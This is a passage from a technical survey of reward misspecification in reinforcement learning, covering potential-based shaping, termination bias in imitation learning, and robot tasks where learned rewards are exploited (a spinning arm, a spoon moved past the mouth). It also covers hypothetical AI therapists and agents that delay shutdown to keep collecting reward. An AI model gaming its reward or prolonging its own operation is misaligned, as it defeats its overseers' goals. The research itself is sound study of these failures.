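The term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, which can go undetected in a reward inferred from behaviour, is also a standard tool for speeding up training. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proposed it in 1999 to reward progress without changing which behaviour is best. Simpler bonuses often do change which behaviour is best. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cites a 1998 example in which an agent riding a simulated bicycle earned reward for moving closer to its goal and learned to circle the goal indefinitely instead of reaching it.

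### A bonus that cancels out

The method, potential-based shaping, adds a bonus to the reward for each move from a state $s$ to a state $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the state, and designers usually make it larger near success. Ignoring discounting, a bicycle that moves from a potential of 3 to a potential of 4 gains one point and loses it again on the way back, so riding in a circle earns nothing. Over a trajectory of $N$ steps, the bonuses add up to

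$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The potentials of all intermediate states cancel. If the potential is zero wherever a trajectory ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term is the same for every trajectory from the same start, so the returns of successes and failures keep the same order and the same differences.

A delivery robot loses 1 point per step and earns 20 for reaching its goal. Its return is 10 if it arrives in 10 steps, −5 if it crashes at step 5, and −50 if it wanders until time runs out at step 50. Shaping adds the change in potential to the reward at each step, where the potential is minus the distance to the goal. The potential is −10 at the start and is set to zero at every ending, so without discounting each return rises by 10, to 20, 5 and −40. If the crashed state had a potential of 20 instead, perhaps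 because a model that estimates progress misclassified the crashed robot as parked, crashing would return 25 and become the robot's best option.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that the original analysis had not considered the potential of final states. In his example, an agent chooses between an ending with reward 100 and potential 10 and another with reward 0 and potential 1,000. Shaping gives the second ending the higher return for every discount factor above 10/99 (about 0.1). Dropping the bonus on the last step, which Grześ had suggested earlier, only moves the problem to the states just before the end. He instead sets the potential to zero wherever a trajectory stops, including at a time limit. The same state can keep its usual potential in trajectories that pass through it.

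Without discounting, it is also safe to give all endings the same non-zero potential $C$. With discounting, this adds $\gamma^N C$ to the return, which favours ending early if $C$ is positive and ending late if it is negative. A progress score learned from data can easily break both rules, since it need not be zero, or even equal, for every kind of failure.

### Adding a constant to every step

The robot's best behaviour also depends on the reward it receives just for taking another step. The rows of this table differ only by a constant added to the reward at every step.

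| Reward per step | Arrives at step 10 | Crashes at step 5 | Wanders for 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −30 | −25 | −250 |
| −1 (true reward) | 10 | −5 | −50 |
| +1 | 30 | 5 | 50 |

Adding 2 to the true reward at each step moves wandering from the worst of the three behaviours to the best. Subtracting 4 makes crashing the best. Success remains the best only if the added constant is between −3 and 1.5, and wandering is better than crashing whenever the constant exceeds 1.

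With discounting, adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step is another case of a potential that isn't zero at the end. A potential of $-c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state gives a bonus of exactly $c$ per step. If the potential dropped to zero at the end, the bonus on the last step would be $c/(1-\gamma)$, as much as collecting $c$ at every step forever, and every trajectory would gain the same total regardless of length. Adding only the constant leaves out that final correction.

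Comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal a constant added to the reward at each step. Suppose a robot reaches its goal in one five-step clip and crashes in another. The clips total 15 and −5 under the true reward, and 25 and 5 when 2 is added to each step. The difference is 20 under both rewards, so they have the same loss and the same preference accuracy on any set of equal-length comparisons. This is consistent with Skalse and colleagues' proof that unlimited comparisons determine every reward, because the proof requires comparisons of all possible pieces of behaviour, including pieces of different lengths.

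*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) reports this problem in grid worlds (simple simulated maps made of square cells) where episodes could end early. Without a correction, rewards fitted in the standard way performed very badly, whether the preferences came from people or from a simulation. The problem disappears if all episodes have the same length, because adding a constant to the reward at each step then changes every return by the same amount. Christiano and colleagues, among others, fixed the length of their episodes, and Knox and colleagues suspect that this practice became common partly because learned rewards do so poorly without it.

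Another remedy is to let clips continue after the end of the episode, with a known reward of 0 for each added step. Comparing a robot that is still driving with one that has already crashed then gives information about what a step of driving is worth relative to 0. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 30 randomly generated grid worlds. The simulated judges preferred clips whose moves fell least short of the best available ones, so the learned score of the best move in each state should have been 0. Including steps after the end brought these scores much closer to 0, but not all the way.

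The same paper measured how often the leftover constant matters. An agent can use a learned score directly, by choosing the highest-scoring move in each state, or it can treat the score as a reward and maximise the sum. The constant doesn't affect the direct method, but it determines whether an agent maximising the sum seeks or avoids the end of the episode. An agent that doesn't discount can repeat a loop with a positive total forever, but if every loop through the grid has a negative total, it must eventually end the episode. Across 1,080 runs in 90 small grid worlds, the two methods performed differently in only 75. In 73 of those, the sign of the highest loop total correctly predicted which method did better, as the theory describes.

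### Imitators that won't finish or give up early

Imitation learning researchers have studied the same bias under the names survival bias and termination bias. In generative adversarial imitation learning, a discriminator network learns to distinguish an expert's moves from the agent's. If $D$ is its estimated probability that a move came from the expert, the agent's reward is usually either $-\log(1-D)$ or $\log D$. Both increase with $D$, but the first is always positive and the second always negative. When the discriminator rates the expert and the agent as equally likely to have made a move ($D = 0.5$), the rewards are +0.69 and −0.69 per step.

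Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, show that a positive reward can stop an agent from finishing even with a perfect discriminator. Suppose each expert move earns $R$ and every other move earns 0. An agent can copy the expert until one move before the goal, then alternate between a wrong move and an expert move for as long as it likes. Skipping the final move costs it $\gamma^{p-1}R$, where $p$ is the length of the expert's path, and the endless alternation earns

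$$\gamma^p R + \gamma^{p+2} R + \dots = \frac{\gamma^p R}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

Looping yields at least as much discounted reward as finishing if $\gamma \ge 1 - \gamma^2$, which holds for every discount factor above 0.618. In practice the discount factor is close to 1.

A negative reward pushes the agent to end the episode quickly, which can look like successful imitation. In one experiment, Jena and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output $D$ at 0.5, so the reward contained no information about the expert. An agent with the negative reward still learned the task in their two simplest grid worlds, where an episode ended early only if the agent reached the goal. In three others, opening the wrong door or touching lava could also end the episode, and agents with the negative reward learned poor policies even with a working discriminator. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation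 learning* (2021) similarly distinguishes tasks where the aim is to survive, which suit a positive reward per step, from tasks that end only at the goal, which suit a penalty. When an agent can also die, too large a penalty favours the shortest route to any ending.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) addresses the problem by learning a reward for the state after the episode ends, instead of leaving it at 0. That state lasts forever, so even a small reward there adds up. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 0.1 per step after the end adds 9.9 to the value of finishing. But the learned reward is the same whether the episode ended in a delivery or a crash, and in Jena and colleagues' experiments this method also settled on poor policies when episodes could end in failure.

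Jena and colleagues instead propose $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which is positive for moves that look like the expert's and negative for those that don't. It is 0 when the discriminator cannot tell, so an uninformative score favours neither prolonging nor ending the episode. With a perfect discriminator, neither looping nor quitting early can earn more than the expert's path. In their experiments, averaged over three random seeds, this reward did better than the alternatives when episodes could end in failure. Rewards fitted to comparisons have no such zero, because comparisons determine only differences in reward.

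### Paying for the means as if they were the end

The bicycle that circled its goal earned reward for something useful only as a step towards something else. Marklund and colleagues ask how much of this confusion an agent can tolerate. They call what a person wants for its own sake a terminal goal, and what the person wants as a means to it an instrumental goal. Let $r$ be the true reward of a state and $V_*$ its value, meaning how much more reward than average a perfect agent can expect to collect from that state on. A learned reward confuses the two to degree $\beta$ if, up to a shift and a change of scale,

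$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*.$$

Their example has three states. In the common state nothing happens, and an agent that tries to leave has a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step of reaching the instrumental goal, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward $M$ and returns the agent to the common state. The table shows the case $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 1{,}000$, with the value of the common state set to 0.

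| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward at $\beta = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 979 | 18.6 |
| Terminal goal | 1,000 | 990 | 999.8 |

The best policy under the true reward keeps moving. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 999 points, or 9.8 per step. The learned reward still ranks the terminal goal far above the other states and gives this cycle 10.0 per step. But it gives an agent that stays at the instrumental goal 18.6 per step, so staying there is the best policy under the learned reward. The true reward for staying is −1 per step, the worst result in this environment. The confusion in this example is 2%, and the threshold for this failure is about 1.1%.

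Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing happens for any fixed degree of confusion $\beta$, however slight, if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. The proof, in a longer version of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), shows that $\epsilon < \beta/3$ and $M > 9/\beta^2$ are sufficient. These conditions are stricter than necessary. For a confusion of 2%, they require $M$ above 22,500, although 1,000 was enough in the table.

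How much confusion an agent can tolerate depends heavily on the environment. If the average wait in the common state falls from 100 steps to 2 and $M$ stays at 1,000, staying at the instrumental goal becomes best only when the confusion exceeds about 57%. If the wait is a single step, the full cycle is still slightly better even when the learned reward equals the value function. Marklund and colleagues name two properties that make an environment dangerous: states with high reward are hard to visit often, and the agent can easily stay indefinitely in some state with high value but poor reward.

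Fitting a reward to comparisons can produce this confusion even when the people comparing make no mistakes. Suppose people judge a clip by the reward in it plus the value of the state where it ends, so that they prefer a robot that is about to succeed. The standard method assumes that they judge only by the reward in the clip. If the comparisons are between single moves from the same state, and together they link all the states, then with unlimited data the method learns $V_*$ itself, plus a constant. In the three-state example with $\epsilon = 0.01$, an agent trained on this reward gets stuck at the instrumental goal for any $M$ above about 1.01. Longer clips contain more true reward relative to the value at the end, so the learned reward becomes a mixture of the two. In an environment like the one in the table, however, even a small share of value in the mixture is enough to cause the failure.

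This seems to contradict the finding of Knox and colleagues (2023) that people's attention to the future can be harmless. The difference is in how the value enters the learned reward. Their simulated judges looked at how much each move improved or worsened the situation, so the learned score approximates the optimal advantage of a move. Without discounting and in a predictable environment, this is

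$$A_*(s, a) = r + V_*(s') - V_*(s),$$

which is potential-based shaping with the value as the potential. No more reward can follow the end of an episode, so the potential there is zero, as Grześ requires. An exact advantage function therefore preserves the best policies. An agent that stays where it is gains nothing from the last two terms, because they cancel. Marklund and colleagues' judges look only at how good the situation is at the end of the clip, so the reward fitted to their choices pays the agent for being in a promising state at every step, with no charge for having been there already.

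Marklund and colleagues give the example of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on learned rewards in 2018. The agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and the trained agent stayed at the top rung instead of fetching the key. Both dangerous properties are present, because completing the level ends the game while the top rung is available at any time. In another game, Private Eye, the agent kept moving back and forth under a suspect's window, sometimes jumping and missing. Marklund and colleagues regard the reward for almost catching the suspect as a separate error.

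They also describe two hypothetical cases. An AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder might earn reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. Because a cured patient leaves, the therapist would earn most by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. And if an agent's owner wants it to shut down, rewarding steps towards shutdown could give it a reason to stay on and keep taking them.

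The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. Their evidence from Montezuma's Revenge is a video of one agent's behaviour and learned reward. It fits their explanation but doesn't measure the degree of confusion. They leave open how often the problem occurs in larger environments.

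### Errors that do no harm

A reward that differs from the true one can also be better for training. Knox and colleagues (2023) trained agents with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in 100 grid worlds. The agents learned faster from advantage scores fitted to 100,000 comparisons than from the true reward, because the scores showed immediately whether a move was good. Shang and colleagues found that a near miss can delay the progress of a policy gradient algorithm. They sort reward errors by their effect on training. An error is harmful if it slows or reverses the gain in true reward, benign if it has little effect, and beneficial if it makes training faster than the true reward would.

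| Error in the learned reward | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A failure scores above success | Harmful: the agent may learn the failure |
| A common failure scores above the policy's average but below success | Harmful: training may stall at the failure |
| An answer other than the best one gets a wrong score below the policy's average | Benign: the answer generally loses probability anyway |
| An answer that the starting policy almost never gives has a wrong score | Benign: it hardly affects the updates |
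| A common, mediocre answer scores too low | Beneficial: training can go straight to the best answer |

These categories differ from those in the theory of shaping, which concerns only whether the ranking of policies stays the same. An error that changes the ranking can be harmless if training never reaches the misranked policies. A reward that ranks every policy correctly can still be poor for training. In the beneficial case, the true reward itself causes the delay.

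The delay is long because the weight on success grows more slowly as near misses take over. In the earlier example of a success worth 1 and a near miss worth 0.8, this weight grows at a rate of about 0.016 at the start. If training reaches a point where 99.99% of answers are either near misses or successes, but only one answer in 10,000 is a success, the average reward is about 0.8. The weight on success then grows at 0.0001 × 0.2, or 0.00002, about 800 times more slowly than at the start. The weight on the near miss hardly grows either, so training nearly stops. If the reward model wrongly scores the near miss at −1, the near miss loses probability from the start and training avoids this slowdown.

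The formal theorem covers a narrower case, with one best answer, one mediocre answer with a positive reward, and other answers that are all equally bad. It also assumes that raising the weight of one answer doesn't directly change the weight of another. The combined starting probability of the bad answers must be at most a tenth of the mediocre answer's reward, and the best answer must start below about 1.4%. Since no reward exceeds 1, the mediocre answer must start at 88% or more. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the numerical example above, where the mediocre answer starts at 20%, although the same growth formula applies.

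The theorem also does not show that training with the true reward is many times slower. Let $p$ be the starting probability of the best answer. The time to reach a high true reward is at least proportional to $p^{-14/13}$ when training uses the true reward, and at most proportional to $p^{-1}$ when the near miss is scored low. The difference between these times grows without limit as $p$ shrinks, as the theorem states, but the ratio of the two bounds grows only as $p^{-1/13}$. Before constants, that is about 3 when $p$ is one in a million. The actual ratio may be larger, since these are bounds.

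The guarantee for rare answers is weaker still. Suppose the scores of some rare answers are wrong by up to 2 points, and we want the trained policy to differ by at most 1% from one trained on the true reward. If the policy's answers have features of length 1, the proof requires a starting probability below about one in 2 million for one unit of training time, and below one in 48 billion for two. In one unit, the weight of the near miss in the example grows by only about a third. The claim may well hold in more cases than the proof covers, but not for unlimited training. In the earlier three-option bandit, a failure that started with probability 0.001 took over once optimisation was strong enough.

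### Partial credit and the measurement of harm

Whether partial credit helps depends on how much a partly correct answer has in common with a correct one. Shang and colleagues extended their theorem to answers with overlapping features, where an update to one answer also changes the probability of others. If the two answers share features, rewarding the partly correct one also makes the correct one more likely. If they are extremely similar, the policy may even need the partial reward to reach the correct answer. If their features point in opposite directions, making the partly correct answer more likely makes the correct one less likely, and the policy may never reach it.

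This may help explain why the starting success rates alone did not determine which reward worked better in the experiment with Qwen3-1.7B. Shang and colleagues also cite work in which a model almost never succeeded at first. In that work, starting with partial credit and then switching to the all-or-nothing reward gave better results than using the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

If some errors are harmless, an accuracy score that counts them all equally should be a poor guide to which reward model to train on. Shang and colleagues therefore changed the definition of ranking accuracy. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, their harm-aware accuracy counts a reward model as correct if

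$$\hat r(y^-) < \max\{\hat r(y^+),\ \bar V\},$$

where $\bar V$ is the average learned reward of the policy's own answers to the same prompt. Suppose this average is 2 and the preferred answer scores 0.5. If the rejected answer scores 1, ordinary accuracy counts an error and harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training should make both answers rarer. If the rejected answer scores 3, both measures count an error. A weakness of the new measure is that it also forgives a reward model that puts an excellent answer below the average, which would stop the policy from learning it. Comparisons alone don't show whether the preferred answer was excellent or merely the better of two poor ones.

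To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They repeated each combination three times. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually lost less of the achievable gain. But the rank correlation between accuracy and gain stayed below 0.4 for every version of the measure, and in some settings it was negative.

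They also tried giving less weight to comparisons between answers the policy was unlikely to produce. This did not help consistently, which suggests errors about rare answers were not the main reason for the weak correlation. The choice of test examples made a clearer difference. Accuracy on the training prompts predicted the gain much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models.

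## Experiments in simulated tasks where the true reward is known

Tien and colleagues found in three simulated tasks that the choice of test examples also matters for robots. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to reach a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. A formula defines the true reward in each task. The researchers hid the formula from the learner and used it to label comparisons without error and to grade the trained robots.

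### Telling a bad reward from bad training

Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward, then replaced its actions with random ones with a probability of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. This produced 324 trajectories, ranging from expert to entirely random, and they used all 52,326 possible pairs as training comparisons. They made another 60 trajectories in the same way and used the 1,770 pairs for testing. They then fitted a small neural network to the training pairs and trained a new policy for a million steps, with the network's output as the reward.

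The new robot may fail because the reinforcement learning algorithm didn't find the behaviour that the learned reward favours, rather than because the reward is wrong. A reward model with low test error therefore counts as misidentified only if the policy trained on it does badly under the true reward and the learned reward scores that policy above one trained on the true reward. All three tasks met both conditions, based on averages over three training runs.

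| Task | Preference accuracy | Policy trained on | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| | | True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | Learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| | | True reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | Learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| | | True reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

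The errors are large. In Reacher, the failing policy leads by almost 42 points of learned return. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that implies odds of about 10¹⁸ to 1 that a person would prefer the failing policy.

Results from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, show why the second condition is needed. With the full set of comparisons, the policy trained on the learned reward earned a true return of 1,236, against 3,447 for the policy trained on the true reward. But the learned reward also scored the policy trained on the true reward higher, at 816 against 191, so it ranked the two correctly. The reinforcement learning algorithm had failed to find behaviour that the learned reward would have scored higher. Tien and colleagues attribute the better reward model to the simplicity of the task, since the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed.

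More comparisons helped much more in some tasks than in others. As their number rose from 780 to 7,140 to 52,326, the success rate rose from 6% to 44% to 60% in Feeding, but only from 4% to 5% to 10% in Reacher. In Itch Scratching, it never exceeded 1.3%.

### Why the spinning arm scored highest

The Reacher model correctly gave a lower score to an arm that only folds than to one that reaches the target, but it gave the highest score to a folded arm that spins. To find out why, Tien and colleagues computed how much the model's output changes when each input changes slightly. They found a small positive weight on joint speed. In the training data, faster states had slightly higher true rewards on average, and the model had learned this correlation.

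A small weight on joint speed makes little difference at ordinary speeds. As an invented example, suppose the learned reward for each step is −10 times the distance to the target plus 0.05 times the joint speed, and speeds in the training data stay below 5. Speed then adds at most 0.25. A still arm folded 0.2 units from the target earns −2 and an arm resting on the target earns 0, so the model ranks such pairs correctly. During reinforcement learning, however, the agent can try any speed. If it spins the folded arm at a speed of 50, it earns −2 + 2.5 = 0.5, more than it would for resting on the target. The researchers found this mechanism in the real model, which also had a wrong weight on one component of the distance to the target and rewarded turning force at one of the joints, which the true reward penalises.

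In Feeding, the error involved a relevant input. The model learned the signed difference in position between the spoon and the mouth instead of the distance between them. Nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the spoon was almost always on the same side of it, where the two measures give the same ranking.

| Position of the spoon | Reward based on distance | Reward based on signed difference |
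|---|---|---|
| 10 cm in front of the mouth | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm past the mouth | −10 | +10 |

Moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head therefore scored higher than feeding the patient. The model again correctly scored the familiar failure, spilling the food, below feeding. The Itch Scratching model had the same error with signed differences and also overvalued movement at two joints. The robot learned to turn the last section of its arm in a circle near the itch.

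Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain these results, because the Reacher model ranked 96.6% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 95.4% of the training pairs. The regularities it had learned hold for all trajectories that come from adding noise to this expert, including those in the test set, but not when a policy behaves unlike any noisy expert. The 52,326 comparisons also provide less information than their number suggests, because they all come from the same 324 trajectories. If hardly any of those trajectories go behind the patient's head, comparing them in every combination can't show what happens there.

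### Removing and hiding inputs

If irrelevant inputs cause the problem, removing them should help. In Reacher, the reward model received the joint angles, joint speeds and target coordinates, none of which appear in the true reward. Removing all of them drastically improved the robot's performance, and the more of them the researchers left in, the worse it performed. Preference accuracy also rose slightly, so the data contained some evidence that these inputs were irrelevant, but not enough for the model to learn to ignore them. In Feeding, removing irrelevant inputs did not help, as expected, since the main error there concerns the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

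Hiding a relevant input from the reward model did more damage. Tien and colleagues compared two reward models for the Feeding task, one that received information about the food and one that did not. With the information, the learned reward trained a robot that succeeded 97% of the time. (The rate in the main experiment was 60%. The improvement probably comes from a larger reward network, since Feeding was the only task in which larger networks kept improving the result.) Without the information, the success rate was 4%, and the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food. The reward model therefore needs this information to learn what people are judging, even though the robot can act well without it.

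In the Itch Scratching task, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough since its last contact, and doesn't press too hard. The reward model received all the positions and forces needed to determine this, but more data, larger networks, error-free labels and the removal of irrelevant inputs didn't produce a robot that could scratch. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added an input that directly recorded whether a scratch had occurred. They suspect that the model learns simple correlations that hold throughout a trajectory more readily than a rule that combines several variables and applies only at certain moments.

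### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Training a policy to check a learned reward takes a lot of computation and can miss errors. Suppose a person prefers outcome A to B and B to C, while the learned reward also ranks A first but ranks C above B. An agent trained on this reward behaves perfectly as long as it can reach A. If A later becomes unavailable, it chooses C, the worst outcome. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to argue for comparing reward functions directly, which it does with a measure called the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance.

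Two rewards can look very different without favouring different behaviour, so EPIC first removes any potential-based shaping. It replaces each reward $R$ with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr],$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are states and actions drawn independently at random. If shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')$ for arriving in state $s'$, the average reward for leaving $s'$ is lower by $\Phi(s')$, and the second term cancels the bonus. The other terms remove the rest of the shaping in the same way. EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance:

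$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale and shaping, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards, and 1 for exact opposites.

Tien and colleagues used EPIC to compare how closely a small reward network and a larger one matched the true reward. On transitions from the training data, the larger network was slightly closer, at a distance of 0.210 against 0.233 (correlations of 0.91 and 0.89). On transitions that occurred during reinforcement learning, the larger network was farther from the true reward, at a distance of 0.707 against 0.598 (correlations of zero and 0.28).

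Errors in the labels had a similar effect, though the evidence from EPIC is weaker. The researchers simulated four flawed judges. The first made errors in about 3% of labels, following the Bradley–Terry model. The second gave slightly less weight to earlier rewards, the third flipped 10% of labels at random, and the fourth skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor. Preference accuracy stayed high, but the trained policies got much worse. A reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy could train a worse policy than one with 98.5% accuracy and less data. The fourth judge is especially relevant to how reward models score failures. Without its missing comparisons, the reward model did at least as well on the test pairs as one with complete, error-free labels, but it trained a far worse robot policy.

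In Feeding, the reward model trained on labels with Bradley–Terry errors was closer to the true reward than the one trained on error-free labels when measured on the training data (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it during reinforcement learning (0.164 against 0.130). But all four distances correspond to correlations between 0.95 and 0.97, and each is an average of only three runs. The difference in performance was much larger than one would expect from these distances.

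A low EPIC distance does come with a guarantee. Gleave and colleagues proved that if $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the best policies under rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, using $\pi_B$ instead of $\pi_A$ costs at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D$$

in return under $R_A$. The number $K$ measures how much more often either policy makes some transition than that transition occurs in the coverage distribution. If a policy makes a transition that the coverage distribution leaves out altogether, no finite $K$ exists and the guarantee is void. This is the position of anyone who measures EPIC on the training data and then trains an agent that spins. Broad coverage avoids the problem but makes $K$ large, which weakens the bound.

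*STARC* (2023) also objects that EPIC gives no upper bound on how much reward an agent loses relative to what it could have earned, which is usually what matters. EPIC gives no lower bound either, so a large distance doesn't prove that any policy will do badly. Gleave and colleagues had pointed out that no distance could give a lower bound for every environment, since all policies do equally well where the agent's actions have no effect. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) identifies the need for broad coverage as EPIC's main practical weakness. EPIC also requires the true reward, or a trusted substitute, so it is mainly useful for benchmarks.

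### When a wrong reward works

Outside benchmarks, an engineer has to examine the reward model itself. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) did this by mapping which inputs most affect the output, then testing the models on hand-made cases. They had fitted the models directly to the true reward on transitions from an expert, which should be easier than learning from comparisons.

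In one task, an agent moves through a small grid to a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner. It earns 1 for covering the block and 0 otherwise. The saliency map showed that the reward model responded almost entirely to the image after each move, even though it would need the image before the move to know where the goal was. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the model had instead learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if not. This rule gives the correct reward in the training data, where the block disappears from view only when the agent covers it. Their test cases confirmed the guess. When they deleted the goal from the image, the model gave a reward of almost 1. When they added a second goal and put the agent on the first, it gave almost 0.

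They then trained an agent on this reward in a grid that always had two goals. The learned reward was now wrong everywhere, at about 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere. Yet the agent earned almost the same true return as one trained on the true reward, because covering a goal still reduced the number of visible goals and so gave the highest reward available. The rule would fail in a grid with an object that removes all the goals, because the agent would earn reward for going to that object.

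The results in Atari games were equally mixed. In Breakout, the reward model relied mostly on the position of the ball. In Seaquest, it relied on the score display, which changes when the player earns a point. (Breakout updates its display one step later, too late to be useful.) When Michaud and colleagues removed the display from Seaquest, the model's predictions became much noisier, but an agent trained on them still earned 540 points, compared with 712 when the display was present. Agents trained on the true reward earned 934 without the display and 1,746 with it. Although the Breakout model looked sensible, an agent trained on it earned only 39% as much as one trained on the true reward, about the same share as in Seaquest with the display.

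Maps of this kind can show that a model uses the wrong information, but not whether this will make an agent fail, because they treat all changes in output alike. Doubling every reward changes the outputs without affecting behaviour, while a tiny change that swaps the order of the two best states can change behaviour completely.

### Rewards that cannot train a second agent

A learned reward that works for one agent can also fail for another. Researchers usually test only the agent that trained alongside the reward model. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze the finished reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

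McKinney and colleagues ran the experiment in HalfCheetah with 2,000 simulated comparisons of 50-step clips, and varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons. They trained ten reward models per setting and five new agents on each model. With more training, the original agent did better but the new agents did worse. The likely cause is the mix of clips, though this is a hypothesis they did not test by changing the mix directly. When the original agent trained for 8 million steps in total, most of the compared clips showed good running, while at 1 million steps they covered the whole range from bad to good. A new agent starts out bad, so a model fitted mostly to good running would give it poor guidance.

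The error is visible in their second environment, a grid with two rooms. The agent earns reward for staying in the inner room, so the original agent rarely visits the outer one and the comparisons contain little information about it. A single reward network sometimes gave an outer location a higher reward than any in the inner room, and some of the new agents then earned almost no true reward. Averaging five networks, each fitted to a different resampling of the comparisons, lowered these false peaks because they rarely occurred in the same place across networks. With the average, every new agent did at least as well as the original one. The usual evaluation would have shown no difference, because the original agents performed about equally well with one network or five.

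The pattern did not hold in a smaller grid with a single goal, where longer training increased the EPIC distance from the true reward after 400,000 steps but the new agents did not get worse.

### Penalties, new comparisons and stated reasons

Tien and colleagues tried to keep the agent close to the training data, since the reward model's errors lie outside it. They trained a classifier to distinguish the agent's transitions from those in the training data, used it to estimate the KL divergence between the two, and subtracted a multiple of this estimate from the reward. None of the four multiples they tried helped, and performance got even worse. The classifier was also a learned function with its own errors, which the agent exploited.

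Tien and colleagues also tried collecting new comparisons during training. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled 10 trajectories from the current policy, compared them with each other and with earlier trajectories, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the policies still performed poorly. Tien and colleagues call this attempt preliminary, and the failure may reflect the details of their procedure, since Christiano and colleagues had much better results with a similar cycle.

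A different remedy is to ask people for their reasons. Suppose every comparison shows a robot lifting either a large red box or a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large red box. Size and colour predict these choices equally well, so a reward model could learn either. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) add a short explanation to each choice, such as that the robot picked up the large box. A language model turns the explanation into a direction in the space where the reward model represents trajectories. The reward model is then trained to predict the choice from differences along that direction and discouraged from using other differences. When the researchers swapped the colours, the method was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives. It would help less with an error like the one in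 Feeding. A person who explains that the spoon got closer to the mouth has named the right feature, but the explanation doesn't specify how the reward should change on the far side of the mouth.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

Most of the flawed hand-written rewards that Pan and colleagues examined had a clear positive correlation with the true reward, but agents still exploited some of them. The correlation was lower for the behaviour of fully trained agents than for that of agents early in training. Similarly, the learned rewards of Tien and colleagues were less accurate where the agent ended up. In four of the five cases with low true reward, the true reward dropped suddenly as the policy network grew, so the drop was hard to predict from results with smaller networks.

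A hand-written reward does have the advantage that most of it may be right. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the formula and learn only a correction $g$, which they add to the reward for each transition. Their method, preference-based reward repair, also needs a reference policy, which can be a mediocre one. Each round has four steps:

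1. Train a policy on the current reward, which in the first round is the hand-written one.
2. Generate trajectories from this policy and from the reference policy.
3. Ask which is better in each pair of one trajectory from either policy.
4. Fit the correction again to all comparisons so far.

The fitting uses the standard preference loss plus two penalties. Let $\tau_w$ be the preferred trajectory in a pair and $\tau_l$ the other. The loss is

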